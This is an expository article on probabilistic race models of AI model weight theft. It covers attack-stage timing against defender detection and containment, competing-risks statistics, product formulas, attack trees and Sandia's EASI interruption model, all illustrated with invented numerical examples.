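# Attacker Progress Against Detection and Response: Modelling Theft of AI Model Weights as a Race

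## The race between an intruder and a defender

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model outside the control of the company that trained it. To steal them over a network, an intruder usually has to break in, reach the machines that hold the weights and copy out a very large file. These steps take time, during which the defender may notice and step in. Race models treat theft as a contest that the intruder wins only by finishing every step before the defender has noticed the intrusion and shut it down.

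The Financial Times has reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3 of 5 on a set of security standards from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* repeated the report but noted that Reuters could not verify it. Even if the rating is right, it doesn't include the durations that a race model requires.

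*Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) distinguishes two ways of layering imperfect defences, blockade and delay, and race models describe the second. In a blockade, the defender hopes that at least one layer will stop each attacker, so the important property of a layer is its probability of failure. In a delay strategy, the defender assumes that every layer will fail and cares about how long that takes and how visible the intruder is in the meantime. The same password can be treated as either, depending on whether one considers how likely an attacker is to guess it or how long the guessing takes.

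### A theft in five stages

Suppose an intruder must complete five stages to steal a model's weights: secure their foothold on a machine inside the developer's network, gain administrator rights, reach the network that holds the weights, get read access to them, and copy them out. Each stage takes 2 days on average. The defender needs 10 days on average to notice the intruder and shut them out. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

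Stage i has mean duration a_i and rate λ_i = 1/a_i, so each a_i is 2 days and each λ_i is 0.5 per day. Attack time, T_A, runs from first entry to completion of the last stage and averages 10 days. The defender's side has two parts. Time to detect, D, runs from first entry until the defender recognises the intrusion. Time to contain, R, runs from that recognition until the intruder can make no further progress. Their sum is the defender's time, T_D = D + R, which is the time the intruder has in which to finish. (Some intrusions the defender would never notice, however long they lasted. For those D is infinite; the undetected fraction, q, is their share, and the example sets it to zero.)

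The defender in this example is five times slower than the intruder at any one stage but still matches the intruder over the whole path. Lohn counts this among the reasons for optimism, because enough layers can make up for a slow defender.

Detection and containment need separate symbols because the defender can lose the race through a delay in either one. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) describes an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot who hijacked his own flight in February 2014 and shortened the time to detection by informing ground control himself. He landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without an escort because the Swiss Air Force did not operate before 8.

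*DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of attack models, describes an earlier model that splits an attack into timed stages, the "compromise graphs" that McQueen and colleagues introduced in 2006. The graphs have five types of stage: recognition, breaching the perimeter, penetration, escalation of privilege and damage. Each stage has a random duration that depends on the component's known vulnerabilities and the attacker's skill. McQueen and colleagues used the graphs to compare the shortest path to compromise with and without a given security measure. This gives T_A but not T_D, which is also needed to judge whether the measure delays the attacker long enough.

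### From guards and barriers to time-based security

People who protect buildings have thought about both halves for much longer. In the US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a "time race" between the adversary and the guards begins when a sensor trips. The purpose of walls and doors is to lengthen the intruder's task after that moment, since anyone can get through a barrier eventually if nobody is watching it. Sandia National Laboratories' *Basics of Physical Protection Systems* (2010), a set of training slides, has the same principle in a stricter form: delay is effective only after detection. (Sandia's interruption model, which discounts alarms that come too late for the guards, grows out of this.)

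Measured from the alarm, a guard force's response time must be shorter than the time the intruder still needs to finish, so R < T_A − D. Adding D to both sides gives the same condition measured from first entry, D + R < T_A.

Winn Schwartau, who ran a security company called Interpact, carried this second form over to computer networks. By his account in Times Higher Education, he and a companion worked it out on bar napkins in Warsaw while their hosts were five hours late. An article followed, *Time-based security explained* (1998), and then a book, *Time Based Security* (1999). Schwartau's target was what he called fortress mentality, the belief that high enough walls will keep attackers out. His rule is that protection time must exceed detection time plus reaction time. He writes protection time as P, a letter that probability needs as well; in terms of attack time the rule is

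T_A > D + R.

Schwartau explains it with a jewellery shop. The plate-glass window gives no protection time because one hammer blow breaks it. The sensors detect the break within a second, and the robbers expect the police to take two minutes to arrive, so they have 121 seconds to fill their bags. For a network, he supposes a system that detects an attack in 10 seconds. Notifying somebody takes 2 minutes, getting that person to where they can act takes 5, and the repair takes 2, so the intruder has 9 minutes and 10 seconds.

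Schwartau sets protection time to zero for networks too, arguing that nobody knows how long their defences will hold. That leaves D + R, which he calls exposure time, and the question becomes how much damage an intruder can do in it. This is prudent if protection cannot be measured, but it ignores any benefit from making the stages harder, so it cannot help a developer choose between harder stages and faster detection. Schwartau's reaction time also differs slightly from R because it includes the repair. Farhang and Grossklags likewise measure it until the defender has restored a safe state, whereas the race ends as soon as the intruder can get no further.

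### When the times vary

Schwartau's rule compares fixed numbers. It is correct for any single intrusion, since the intruder either finishes first or does not, but it becomes unreliable when a developer fills it in with averages.

The hazard of an event is the chance per unit of time that it happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the intruder's hazard of being stopped, μ, is constant at 0.1 per day. Then the defender has roughly a one-in-ten chance of shutting the intruder out on each further day of the intrusion and takes 1/μ = 10 days on average to do so. The chance that the intruder has not been stopped after t days is e^(−μt). Lohn uses the same formula for the chance of escaping discovery. He writes that a constant hazard is the natural choice when there is no reason to think the intruder becomes more or less detectable over time.

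Suppose an intruder needs exactly 20 days, twice the defender's average of 10. This satisfies the rule, but the intruder still steals the weights in e^(−2), or 14 per cent, of attempts. The attack would have to take 46 days to bring that down to 1 per cent.

The rule can also rank two defenders in the wrong order. Suppose an attack takes exactly 10 days. One defender finishes in 1 day in six intrusions out of ten and in 21 days in the other four. This defender averages 9 days and so passes, but loses the weights 40 per cent of the time. Another finishes in 9 days in nineteen intrusions out of twenty and in 49 days in the twentieth. This one averages 11 days and so fails, but loses the weights only 5 per cent of the time. An average gives only a weak guarantee. Against an attack of fixed length t, the chance that T_D exceeds t is at most the average of T_D divided by t (Markov's inequality),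 so a defender who averages 9 days against a 10-day attack could lose the weights up to 90 per cent of the time.

One could instead require the shortest plausible attack to take longer than the slowest plausible defence. Physical security analysts have tried something similar, and a Sandia report, *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology* (Rivera, Robinson and colleagues, 2013), describes the problems with it. Analysts add up one time per obstacle, with little regard to uncertainty, and then reduce the times to those of a highly capable adversary. The result is often unrealistic, and for many sites the guards and barriers needed to meet it are too expensive. A worst-case requirement works even less well for computer intrusions, because the defender's time has no obvious upper limit. Rivera and colleagues propose replacing the single total with a probability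 distribution of delay, built from small samples of test data and expert judgement. That seems the right fix for Schwartau's rule as well. Analysts would still compare the attacker's time with the defender's, but they would estimate how often the defender finishes first.

### The theft probability

The theft probability, P, is the probability that T_A is shorter than T_D. To calculate it, go through every moment at which the theft might finish. Let f_A(t) be the probability density of attack time, so that f_A(t) dt is the chance that the last stage would end in the short interval dt around t. Let S_D(t) be the chance that the defender has not yet finished at t, which is Pr(T_D > t). If the two times are independent, the intruder wins at that moment with probability f_A(t) × S_D(t) dt, and adding up over all moments gives

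P = Pr(T_A < T_D) = ∫₀^∞ f_A(t) S_D(t) dt.

The averages in the running example do not determine f_A and S_D, so calculating P requires further assumptions. Suppose that the intruder's hazard of completing the current stage is constant at 0.5 per day and that μ is constant at 0.1 per day. Around day 10, f_A is about 0.088 per day and S_D is about 0.37, so that day contributes about 0.032 to P. Summing the contributions of all days gives a P of 0.40. This is below one half even though the two average times are equal, because half of the defender's times fall below 7 days and the intruder seldom completes five stages that quickly.

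*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a preprint from the company Bud Ecosystem, calculates the defender's chance of preventing harm, which is 1 − P. It averages, over all values of D + R, the chance that the attack is still unfinished by then. The preprint stresses that detection is not prevention, and illustrates this with an invented example in which harm takes 50 seconds on average and detection takes 10, with a constant hazard for each. The defender prevents the harm 83 per cent of the time if containment is instantaneous, but 46 per cent of the time if it takes 30 seconds.

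Both versions assume that T_A and T_D are independent, which may well be false for real intruders. An intruder who works slowly to stay quiet lengthens both times. Suppose that half of all intruders are loud and need 4 days against a defender who needs 3, and half are quiet and need 16 days against a defender who needs 15. None of them succeeds. But an analyst who had only the two separate lists of times, and treated them as independent, would pair the 4-day attack with the 15-day defence a quarter of the time and report P = 25 per cent. If each intruder were instead a day faster than the defender, all would succeed, but the same analyst would report 75 per cent. Without independence, S_D(t) in the integral must be replaced by the chance that the defender is still unfinished at time t given that the attack takes t, which is much harder to know.

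### Theft as a competing risk

Medical statisticians have worked on this problem for decades. Reeve and Held (2025), in *Competing Risks Survival Analysis*, define competing risks as events whose occurrence rules out the event of interest. Just as a patient who dies cannot later relapse, an intruder whom the defender has shut out cannot later finish that theft. Carstensen (2021), in *Competing risks with Lexis, parametric rates and simulation based confidence intervals*, adds that the list of possible endings must be exhaustive, with exactly one ending per case. If some intruders lose interest and leave, that is a third ending and needs its own hazard.

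Each ending has a cause-specific hazard, the chance per unit of time that the intrusion ends now in that way, given that it has not yet ended in any way. *Competing risks and the clinical community* describes these hazards as momentary forces that pull a case out of its initial state towards one ending or another. In the running example, the hazard of being stopped is a constant 0.1 per day. The hazard of theft, h_A(t), starts at zero because the intruder cannot complete five stages instantly, and it rises as the intruder probably nears the last stage. It is about 0.07 per day on day 5, 0.20 on day 10 and 0.32 on day 20.

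The cumulative incidence of theft, F(t), is the chance that the intruder has stolen the weights by time t. With S(u) for the chance that the intrusion is still under way at time u, neither successful nor stopped,

F(t) = ∫₀^t h_A(u) S(u) du, where S(u) = exp(−∫₀^u [h_A(s) + μ(s)] ds).

When T_A and T_D are independent, h_A(u) S(u) is the same thing as f_A(u) S_D(u). F(t) is then the integral for P, stopped at time t, and as t grows the curve rises and levels off at P. It never reaches 1 unless the defender always loses. As Carstensen notes, the chances of the different endings and the chance of no ending so far always add up to 1, which makes a useful check on the figures for the running example:

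| Day | Weights stolen | Intruder stopped | Still under way | Theft, if stopped cases count as "not yet successful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.4% | 38.5% | 54.1% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 28.7% | 55.1% | 16.2% | 56.0% |
| 20 | 39.9% | 59.7% | 0.4% | 97.1% |
| 30 | 40.2% | 59.8% | under 0.1% | 99.9% |

The last column shows a common mistake. The Kaplan–Meier method, the standard tool for times to a single event, assumes that cases that drop out of view would have continued like those still in view. This is reasonable for a patient who moves abroad but wrong for an intruder whom the defender has thrown out, because that intruder can no longer complete the theft.

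An invented example of ten intrusions shows where the extra risk comes from. The defender stops six of them on day 3. Two of the remaining four succeed on day 8, and the defender stops the other two on day 12. Two of the ten intrusions therefore end in theft, or 20 per cent. Kaplan–Meier gives 50 per cent, because two of the four intrusions still running on day 8 succeed. In effect it counts each of those four as two and a half of the original ten, which adds three thefts that never happened among the six intrusions stopped on day 3.

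*Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* describes estimates like the 50 per cent as the probability of the event in an ideal world without the competing events. For weights, that is a world in which the defender never stops anybody. A developer might want to know this probability when judging how hard the stages are. But even this reading depends on the two times being independent, and *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls that assumption untestable, because once one event has happened, nobody can observe when the other would have. The cumulative incidence curve does not need the assumption if it only describes how past intrusions ended, but it does need complete records, and those for detection times are incomplete. Predicting the curve for a faster defender brings the difficulty back, since one has to assume that h_A would stay the same when μ changed. That might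 not hold, because an intruder who knows that the defender has become faster might hurry.

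## The chance of theft when every delay is memoryless

The 0.40 for the running example came from adding up the chance of theft on every possible day. When all the hazards are constant, a much shorter calculation is possible, and it also shows how much each stage contributes.

### Exponential delays

A delay with a constant hazard follows the exponential distribution. The probability that stage i is still unfinished after t days is therefore e^(−λ_i t), the same formula as for the defender's time. Individual times vary widely. With an average of 2 days, half of all attempts finish within 1.4 days, but 14 per cent take more than 4 days and about one in 150 takes more than 10.

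Exponential delays are memoryless, which means that the time already spent gives no information about the time still to come. Suppose the intruder has worked on a stage for s days without success. The chance that it will take at least t more is

e^(−λ_i(s+t)) / e^(−λ_i s) = e^(−λ_i t),

and s has dropped out. An intruder who has failed for a week to gain administrator rights needs another 2 days on average, exactly like one who started this morning. No other continuous distribution behaves like this.

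Some of an intruder's work is roughly memoryless, such as waiting for an administrator to log in to a machine they control, or guessing at random among a huge number of passwords. But an intruder who works through a short list of passwords gets closer with every failure, and one who is copying a file can see how much is left. Jhawar, Lounis and Mauw, in *A Stochastic Framework for Quantitative Analysis of Attack-Defense Trees*, consider the exponential distribution suitable for brute-force attacks, but their worked example gives the password attack two exponential phases in a row, which makes very quick successes rarer than a single phase would.

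For the defender, a constant μ means the traces an intruder left last week do not raise the chance of discovery today. This is questionable, since security teams often work backwards through old logs. The assumption is attractive mainly because it makes the mathematics easy.

### The product formula

Take an attack with a single stage of rate λ, against a defender whose hazard of stopping the intruder is μ. The density of the attack time is λe^(−λt), so the integral for the theft probability becomes

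P = ∫₀^∞ λe^(−λt) e^(−μt) dt = λ/(λ+μ).

In any short interval dt, the intruder finishes with probability λ dt and the defender with probability μ dt. So whenever the race ends, the probability that the intruder has won is λ/(λ + μ). If the intruder has one stage that takes 2 days on average and the defender takes 10 days on average, this is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

Now add a second stage. When the intruder completes the first, the defender has not finished yet, and because the defender's time is memoryless, the remaining wait is again 10 days on average. The second stage is therefore a fresh race, and so is every stage after it. The intruder has to win them all:

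P = λ_1/(λ_1+μ) × λ_2/(λ_2+μ) × … × λ_n/(λ_n+μ).

With five 2-day stages, P = (0.5/0.6)^5 = 0.40, the same as the sum over days.

The order of the stages doesn't affect the product, but their number does, even if the total time stays the same. A single 10-day stage gives a P of 0.50, four 1-day stages and one 6-day stage give 0.43, and five equal stages give 0.40. Dividing the 10 days into more and more stages brings P down towards e^(−1), or 0.37, the value for an attack that takes exactly 10 days. How to count stages is partly a matter of judgement, but an analyst who knows only that the stages follow one another and add up to 10 days on average can still place P between 0.37 and 0.50.

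The formula also implies that successful thefts are faster than attacks in general. Completed stages take 1/(λ+μ) = 1.7 days on average instead of 2, because the defender is more likely to interrupt the slow ones. Successful thefts in the example therefore average 8.3 days, compared with an average of 10 for T_A.

Some stages may set off more alarms than others. If the hazard of being stopped is μ_i during stage i, the factor for that stage is λ_i/(λ_i+μ_i). Suppose the hazard is 0.3 per day instead of 0.1 while the attacker is gaining administrator rights. The factor for that stage falls from 0.83 to 0.63, and P falls from 0.40 to 0.30.

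Other models leave out durations and give each step a fixed chance of detection. Soikkeli, Casale and colleagues do this for attacks that disrupt a website in *Redundancy Planning for Cost Efficient Resilience to Cyber Attacks*. If the defender detects each step with probability p_d, an attack of n steps succeeds completely with probability (1−p_d)^(n−1). The exponent is n−1 because detection at the end of the last step comes too late. In the running example, the defender stops the intruder during any given stage with probability 0.1/0.6, or one in six. Using this value for p_d gives a five-step attack a 0.48 chance of success. The race model gives 0.40 because the defender can also win during the last stage.

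The two approaches differ more when a developer makes a step harder. Soikkeli and colleagues estimate how long steps take (24 hours for the first use of an exploit, 6 hours to use it again elsewhere), but p_d does not depend on those times. In their model, doubling the length of a step delays the disruption without making it less likely. In a race, lengthening a stage from 2 days to 4 raises the defender's chance of stopping the intruder there from 17 to 29 per cent.

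Both kinds of detection can occur in the same attack. Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou (2010), in *Beyond attack trees*, distinguish detection at the start of a stage, during it, at the moment it succeeds and afterwards. A constant hazard describes detection during a stage. Detection at the moment of success is a single chance, so it multiplies P by a separate factor for each stage. If completing each of the five stages also carried a 5 per cent chance of immediate discovery and expulsion, P would be 0.40 × 0.95^5, or 0.31.

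### The intrusion as a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a process that moves at random between states, where the chances of the next move depend only on the current state. The five-stage theft is a Markov chain with seven states. Five of them are numbered 0 to 4, for the number of stages the intruder has completed, and the other two are the end states "stolen" and "stopped". From each numbered state, the chain moves to the next number (or from 4 to "stolen") at a rate of 0.5 per day, and to "stopped" at a rate of 0.1 per day. It never leaves an end state.

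| Stages completed | Chance that the intruder gets this far | Chance that the defender stops the intruder here |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 83.3% | 13.9% |
| 2 | 69.4% | 11.6% |
| 3 | 57.9% | 9.6% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 8.0% |
| 5 (stolen) | 40.2% | – |

The defender is equally effective in every state, but most catches happen early because fewer intruders reach the later states. An intruder spends an average of 1.7 days in each numbered state they reach, so intrusions last 6.0 days on average across all outcomes.

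The product formula is enough for a chain this simple. For chains with branches and loops, Jhawar and colleagues set out the standard method, which uses two matrices. Q contains the probabilities of moving between unfinished states, and R contains the probabilities of moving from those states into each end state. Then N = (I−Q)^(−1), where I is the identity matrix, contains the expected number of visits to each unfinished state, and N × R contains the chance of each ending. In the running example, the top row of N is the middle column of the table without its last entry. The chance of being in each state at time t is given by e^(Gt), where G is the matrix of transition rates.

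### A defender who must notice and then contain

So far a single rate μ has described the defender's total time, but detection and containment can each have their own constant hazard. If δ is the hazard of recognising the intrusion and ρ is the hazard of containing it once recognised, then the detection time D averages 1/δ and the containment time R averages 1/ρ.

Against a one-stage attack the defender must now win two races in a row. Recognition comes before the theft with probability δ/(δ+λ). If it does, the intruder's remaining time is still exponential with rate λ, so containment also comes first with probability ρ/(ρ+λ). The intruder wins in all other cases:

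P = 1 − [δ/(δ+λ)] × [ρ/(ρ+λ)].

Suppose the attack takes 10 days on average, detection 8 and containment 2. Then λ is 0.1, δ is 0.125 and ρ is 0.5, and P = 1 − 0.56 × 0.83 = 0.54. If detection and containment were instead a single exponential delay averaging 10 days, P would be 0.50. The two phases give a higher chance of theft despite the same average because they finish within 2 days in only 8 per cent of intrusions, compared with 18 per cent for the single delay, and a quick response is valuable when the intruder might succeed at any moment.

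The 0.54 chance of theft is the sum of a 0.44 chance that the theft succeeds before anyone recognises the intrusion and a 0.09 chance that it succeeds between recognition and containment (the figures are rounded). *Stochastic Analysis of Cybersecurity Defense Strategies Under Single Attack Scenario* (Kim, 2026) derives an expression of the same form as the 0.09 term for the chance that a memoryless attack falls between a defensive action and the next observation.

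Swapping δ and ρ leaves the formula unchanged. A defender who takes 2 days on average to notice the intruder and then 8 to shut them out loses just as often as one who takes 8 days to notice and then 2 to respond. This would no longer hold if the intruder worked faster after realizing that the defender had noticed.

With several stages, it is tempting to work out the two-phase result for each stage and multiply. For one 2-day stage P is 0.90, and 0.90^5 is 0.59. This is wrong, because it puts the defender back to the beginning at every stage, as if a team that had recognised the intruder on Monday had forgotten about it by Wednesday. The chain needs ten unfinished states instead of five, one for each number of completed stages before recognition and one for each after it. Solving it gives

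P = (ρA − δB)/(ρ − δ),

where A is the product formula with δ in place of μ, and B the product formula with ρ in place of μ (δ and ρ must differ). With the same detection and containment times as before, A is 0.33, B is 0.03 and P is 0.43. A is also the chance that the theft succeeds before anyone recognises the intrusion. So in nearly a quarter of the successful thefts the defender already knows about the intruder.

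### Steps in parallel and alternative steps

Real intruders may have several routes to their goal, rather than a single line of stages. Security analysts often describe these routes with an attack tree, which has the intruder's goal at the root and breaks it down into smaller and smaller steps. *Reasoning about Moving Target Defense in Attack Modeling Formalisms* (Ballot, Malvone and colleagues, 2022) defines the two usual ways of breaking down a goal: an AND, which requires the intruder to complete every step, and an OR, which requires only one.

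An ordinary AND does not put the steps in order, which Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou count among the main limitations of attack trees. They add triggers, so that one step can start only after another has succeeded. Jhawar and colleagues use a separate "sequential" AND. By contrast, Kumar, Guck and Stoelinga (2015), in *Time Dependent Analysis with Dynamic Counter Measure Trees*, start all the steps under an AND at once and leave ordered steps to future work. If the five stages of the running example could all start on the first day, the attack would take 4.6 days on average instead of 10, and P would be 0.65 instead of 0.40.

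Usually only some of the steps can overlap. Suppose the intruder can gain administrator rights and reach the network that holds the weights at the same time. Overlapping these steps helps the intruder if a single hazard of 0.1 per day covers the whole intrusion. The first of the two steps to finish does so at a combined rate of 1 per day, so the intruder gets through that period with probability 1/1.1, or 0.91, and then through the remaining step with probability 0.83. The probability of getting through both is 0.76, compared with 0.69 when the steps follow one another. The two steps take 3 days on average instead of 4, and P for the whole theft rises from 0.40 to 0.44.

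If each activity instead carries its own hazard of 0.1, an intruder who does two at once faces a hazard of 0.2. The chance of getting through is then 1/1.2 × 0.83, or 0.69, the same as in sequence. Overlapping the activities saves a day but doubles the hazard during the overlap. The chance is also unchanged when the steps have unequal lengths, because each activity is a separate race between completion and discovery, and the intruder has to win both, whenever they take place.

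Which assumption fits depends on what reveals the intruder. Malware on a disk can be found at any time while the intruder is inside, whereas failed logins and network scans can reveal the intruder only while the intruder is trying passwords or scanning. A mixture seems most realistic. With a background hazard of 0.05 and another 0.05 for each activity, the chance of completing both steps in parallel is 0.72, so the intruder keeps about half the benefit of working in parallel. If doing both at once is itself conspicuous and raises the hazard during the overlap to 0.3, the chance falls to 0.64, and the intruder would do better to take the steps one at a time.

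When the intruder tries two memoryless techniques at once and needs only one to succeed, their rates add. For example, two ways of gaining administrator rights, each taking 2 days on average, have a combined rate of 1 per day. The chance of completing the stage then rises from 0.83 to 0.91 if there is one hazard for the whole intrusion, but stays at 0.83 if each technique has its own hazard.

Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou model an attack on a server that employees reach by telephone line. The intruder first dials numbers until a modem answers, which takes 28 hours on average, and then tries three techniques at once: guessing the password (2.8 hours on average), tricking somebody into revealing it (55 hours), and finding and exploiting a vulnerability (2.8 hours for each part). The three techniques together take only 2.0 hours on average, so dialling accounts for nearly all of the attack's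 average of about 30 hours. Trying all three at once saves less than an hour over guessing the password alone, and would probably not be worth it if each technique carried its own risk of discovery.

They also note that an intruder may not try everything at once, and they offer a version in phases, with the password techniques first and the vulnerability afterwards. Phases are hard to justify when steps are memoryless. An intruder who can use only one technique at a time should pick the one with the best chance of success before discovery and stay with it, because failure so far doesn't make later failure more likely. People give up on a technique because they come to doubt that it will ever work, but a technique whose delay is exponential with a known rate is certain to work given enough time.

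### Countermeasures that delay and detection that ends the campaign

Kumar and colleagues also add countermeasures to the tree. Each is a detection event followed by a mitigation event, both with exponential delays, the same sequence as recognition and containment. They apply the tree to an attack by a malicious insider, taken from earlier work by Roy, Kim and Trivedi, and follow the probability of success over ten hours. The countermeasures slow the insider, but given enough time the insider is still certain to succeed.

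Part of the reason is how they obtain the rates. They start from a probability p that a step succeeds within a time t and set λ = −ln(1−p)/t. A step with a 25 per cent chance of success in 10 hours gets a rate of 0.029 per hour, which implies a 94 per cent chance within 100 hours. This is reasonable if the other 75 per cent of attempts fail only for lack of time. If three in four insiders lack the skill and will never succeed, the conversion treats Lohn's blockade as a delay.

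Their general argument is that an attacker with enough time always succeeds, because any cumulative distribution function approaches 1 as time passes. This is true of an exponential step by itself, but not of an intrusion that the defender can end, because the cumulative incidence of theft then levels off at P. If an insider always succeeds in the end, the countermeasures must only be delaying the theft.

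In a model by Jhawar and colleagues, such a delay arises when a successful countermeasure sends the intruder back to repeat a step. The intruder scans a network, gains high privileges by guessing a password or exploiting a vulnerability, and then runs malicious scripts on a server. Without defences this takes 1.95 time units on average. Defences that keep changing the network's addresses and layout raise it to 2.45, and adding frequent patches and forced password changes raises it to 2.82. The intruder's chance of success within 5 time units falls from 97 to 91 and then to 86 per cent. They acknowledge that the rates are arbitrary, so only the mechanism is of interest. The address-changing defences take effect before the intruder's next success in one case out of three. The intruder therefore scans 1.5 times on average instead of once, and since each scan takes 1 time unit, this accounts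 for all of the increase from 1.95 to 2.45.

The intruder loses a completed step here. Interrupting an unfinished memoryless step would not set the intruder back, because there is no partial progress to lose. This is an artefact of the exponential distribution. In practice, a forced password change does set back an intruder who is halfway through a list of candidate passwords.

In the running example, setting the intruder back is much less effective than shutting them out. Shutting the intruder out for good, at a rate of 0.1 per day, prevents 60 per cent of thefts. If the defender only undoes the last completed stage, at the same rate, the intruder still steals the weights every time, but takes 11.9 days on average instead of 10. The extra time is useful if something else can end the intrusion. When the defender takes both kinds of action, each at 0.1 per day, P falls to 0.36, from 0.40 with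 shutouts alone.

A delaying countermeasure can work without detecting anybody. Ballot and colleagues study moving target defence, in which the defender keeps changing some property of the system, such as a server's address every 20 minutes, so that what the intruder has learned goes out of date. This can slow even an attack that nobody has seen before. It also costs money and can disrupt the service even when there is no attack, so it is hard to choose how often to make the change. Ballot and colleagues present it as a complement to conventional defences, which fits the numbers above.

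The defender's response to detection may also fail to end the campaign. Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou's method originally assumed that an attack stopped whenever the defender detected it. They later extended the method so that detection could instead change the rates of the remaining steps, for instance because the defender has tightened security without finding the intruder.

A defender may also close one route and leave the others open. Caiazzi, Iannucci and colleagues give an example in *From attack trees to timed stochastic games* with three routes to the same subgoal. Blocking the route on which the intruder has appeared has a cost of 1 unit, and blocking the subgoal itself has a cost of 2. Blocking the one route has the lower initial cost, but if the intruder then tries the other two, the defender's total cost rises to 3. They also find that changing the duration of a single action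 can completely change the best strategy for both sides, and they criticise most earlier models of intrusion response for leaving time out.

These distinctions matter when a developer estimates ρ from its own records, because R ends only when the intruder can get no further. If the security team resets one password and closes the case while the intruder still has another way in, the ticket shows only the time to a delaying countermeasure. Using that time as R would understate P.

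## Alarms that come too late for the response

In the memoryless models, an alarm in the last minute of a theft can still help, because an exponential containment time is occasionally very short. Such an alarm is too late for a guard force that needs four minutes to cross a site. Sandia developed a model for this situation, the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption (EASI), to assess the protection of nuclear sites. Bennett (1977) presented it in *EASI* as a method simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator. It estimates the probability of interruption, P_I, which is the chance that the guards learn of an attack early enough to arrive before the adversary finishes.

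### How EASI adds up the alarms

The analyst chooses one path to the target and divides it into steps. For each step i, the analyst enters a detection probability, p_i, and the mean and standard deviation of the step's duration, T_i. (The standard deviation measures how far individual times typically differ from the mean.) The analyst also enters the probability c that a detection reaches the guards, and the mean and standard deviation of the guards' response time.

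EASI's response time ends when the guards arrive, and Sandia's analysts estimate separately whether the guards then win the fight. The time to contain, R, covers both the arrival and the fight. If R replaces the response time in EASI, the theft probability P is 1 − P_I.

Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, put every sensor at the start of a step. An alarm in step i then leaves the defender the whole of that step and all the later ones, and

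P_I = Σ_i (1 − cp_1) × … × (1 − cp_(i−1)) × cp_i × Pr(T_i + … + T_n > R).

The factors before cp_i give the chance that no earlier step has raised an alarm, and cp_i is the chance that step i does. The last factor is the chance that the remaining steps take longer than containment. The terms can be summed because only one alarm can be the first. Later alarms don't matter, since they leave the defender less time than the first one did.

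For the last factor, EASI treats all the times as independent and normally distributed. The margin, the remaining time minus R, is then also normal. Its mean m is the difference between the two means, and its standard deviation s is the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations of all the times. The chance of a positive margin is Φ(m/s), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. To simplify the calculation, Bennett and Sasser replace this with 1/(1 + e^(−1.7m/s)), which is nearly the same.

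In one example, a saboteur climbs a fence, crosses a yard, breaks through two locked doors and damages a vital component. A camera has a 30 per cent chance of detecting the saboteur halfway across the yard. Each door has a sensor with a 97 per cent chance of detecting the saboteur, but only after the saboteur has broken through. Nine in ten detections reach the guards, who need 4 minutes to respond. The saboteur needs another 7.6 minutes to finish from the point where the camera can detect them, 3.6 minutes after the first door and 0.1 minutes after the second.

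P_I is only 0.35. The mediocre camera contributes 0.27 of this, the first door sensor 0.08 and the second almost nothing. Raising the camera's detection probability to 80 per cent raises P_I to 0.75. Cutting the response time to 2 minutes raises it to 0.91 without any change to the sensors, because an alarm at the first door now gives the guards enough time to respond.

These results hold for one path. Bennett warned that the method is only as useful as the analyst's choice of paths and data. Sandia National Laboratories' *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* recommends examining every path at a simple site and using a separate program to find the weakest path at a complex one.

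### The critical detection point

The critical detection point is the last point on the intruder's path at which an alarm still leaves enough time for containment. Rivera and colleagues describe how analysts find it by hand, starting at the end of the attack and adding up the step times backwards until the total just exceeds the response time. Only detection at or before that point counts towards interruption.

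A hypothetical theft has four stages, which take 6, 3, 1 and 1 hours. Each stage has a 50 per cent chance of triggering an alarm at its start, every alarm reaches the security team, and containment takes exactly 3 hours.

| Stage | Length | Time left when its alarm sounds | Time left if the last stage takes 3 hours longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 hours | 11 hours | 14 hours |
| 2 | 3 hours | 5 hours | 8 hours |
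| 3 | 1 hour | 2 hours | 5 hours |
| 4 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 4 hours |

The critical detection point comes 8 hours after entry, 2 hours into the second stage. Only the first two alarms come before it, so the team interrupts 1 − 0.5², or 75 per cent, of thefts. Making the alarms at the start of the last two stages perfectly reliable would not change this figure.

Adding 3 hours to the last stage makes all four alarms early enough for the response, and the chance of interruption rises to 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94 per cent. Adding them to the third stage makes only one more alarm early enough, and the chance rises to 88 per cent. Adding them to the first or second stage changes nothing, because the alarms there already leave enough time and the later alarms leave no more than before. The team could also reach 94 per cent by cutting containment time to less than an hour.

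*Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007) lists three measures of how well a site protects a target: minimum time, cumulative probability of detection and timely detection. These can diverge widely. The four-stage theft takes 11 hours against a 3-hour response, and the cumulative probability of detection is 94 per cent, but the probability of timely detection is 75 per cent. If the intruder buys a stolen administrator password and starts at stage 3, only 2 hours of work remain when the first alarm sounds. The 3-hour response then arrives too late, so the probability of timely detection falls to zero even though the sensors and the response have not changed.

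The critical detection point is less definite when times vary. Suppose that each stage time and the containment time have standard deviations equal to a third of their means. An alarm at the start of stage 2 leaves 5 hours on average, and containment takes 3 on average, so m is 2 and s is about 1.5. Containment then succeeds 91 per cent of the time instead of always. An alarm at the start of stage 3 now has an 18 per cent chance of being early enough. These two changes almost cancel out, and the total stays at 75 per cent.

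Variation in the times lowers the guards' chance of interrupting an attack when the best sensor sits close to the critical point. *Path Analysis* (2011), a training exercise from Sandia, describes saboteurs heading for plutonium in a reactor building. The guards need 146 seconds on average to respond, and 97 per cent of detections are reported to them. The first good chance of detection, at 80 per cent, comes as the saboteurs reach the building with 164 seconds of work left. If all the times were fixed, the guards would interrupt 78 per cent of attacks. EASI, which lets the times vary, gives 54 per cent. The 18-second margin is small compared with the spread of the times, so the guards arrive in time after only about 64 per cent of the alarms raised at that point.

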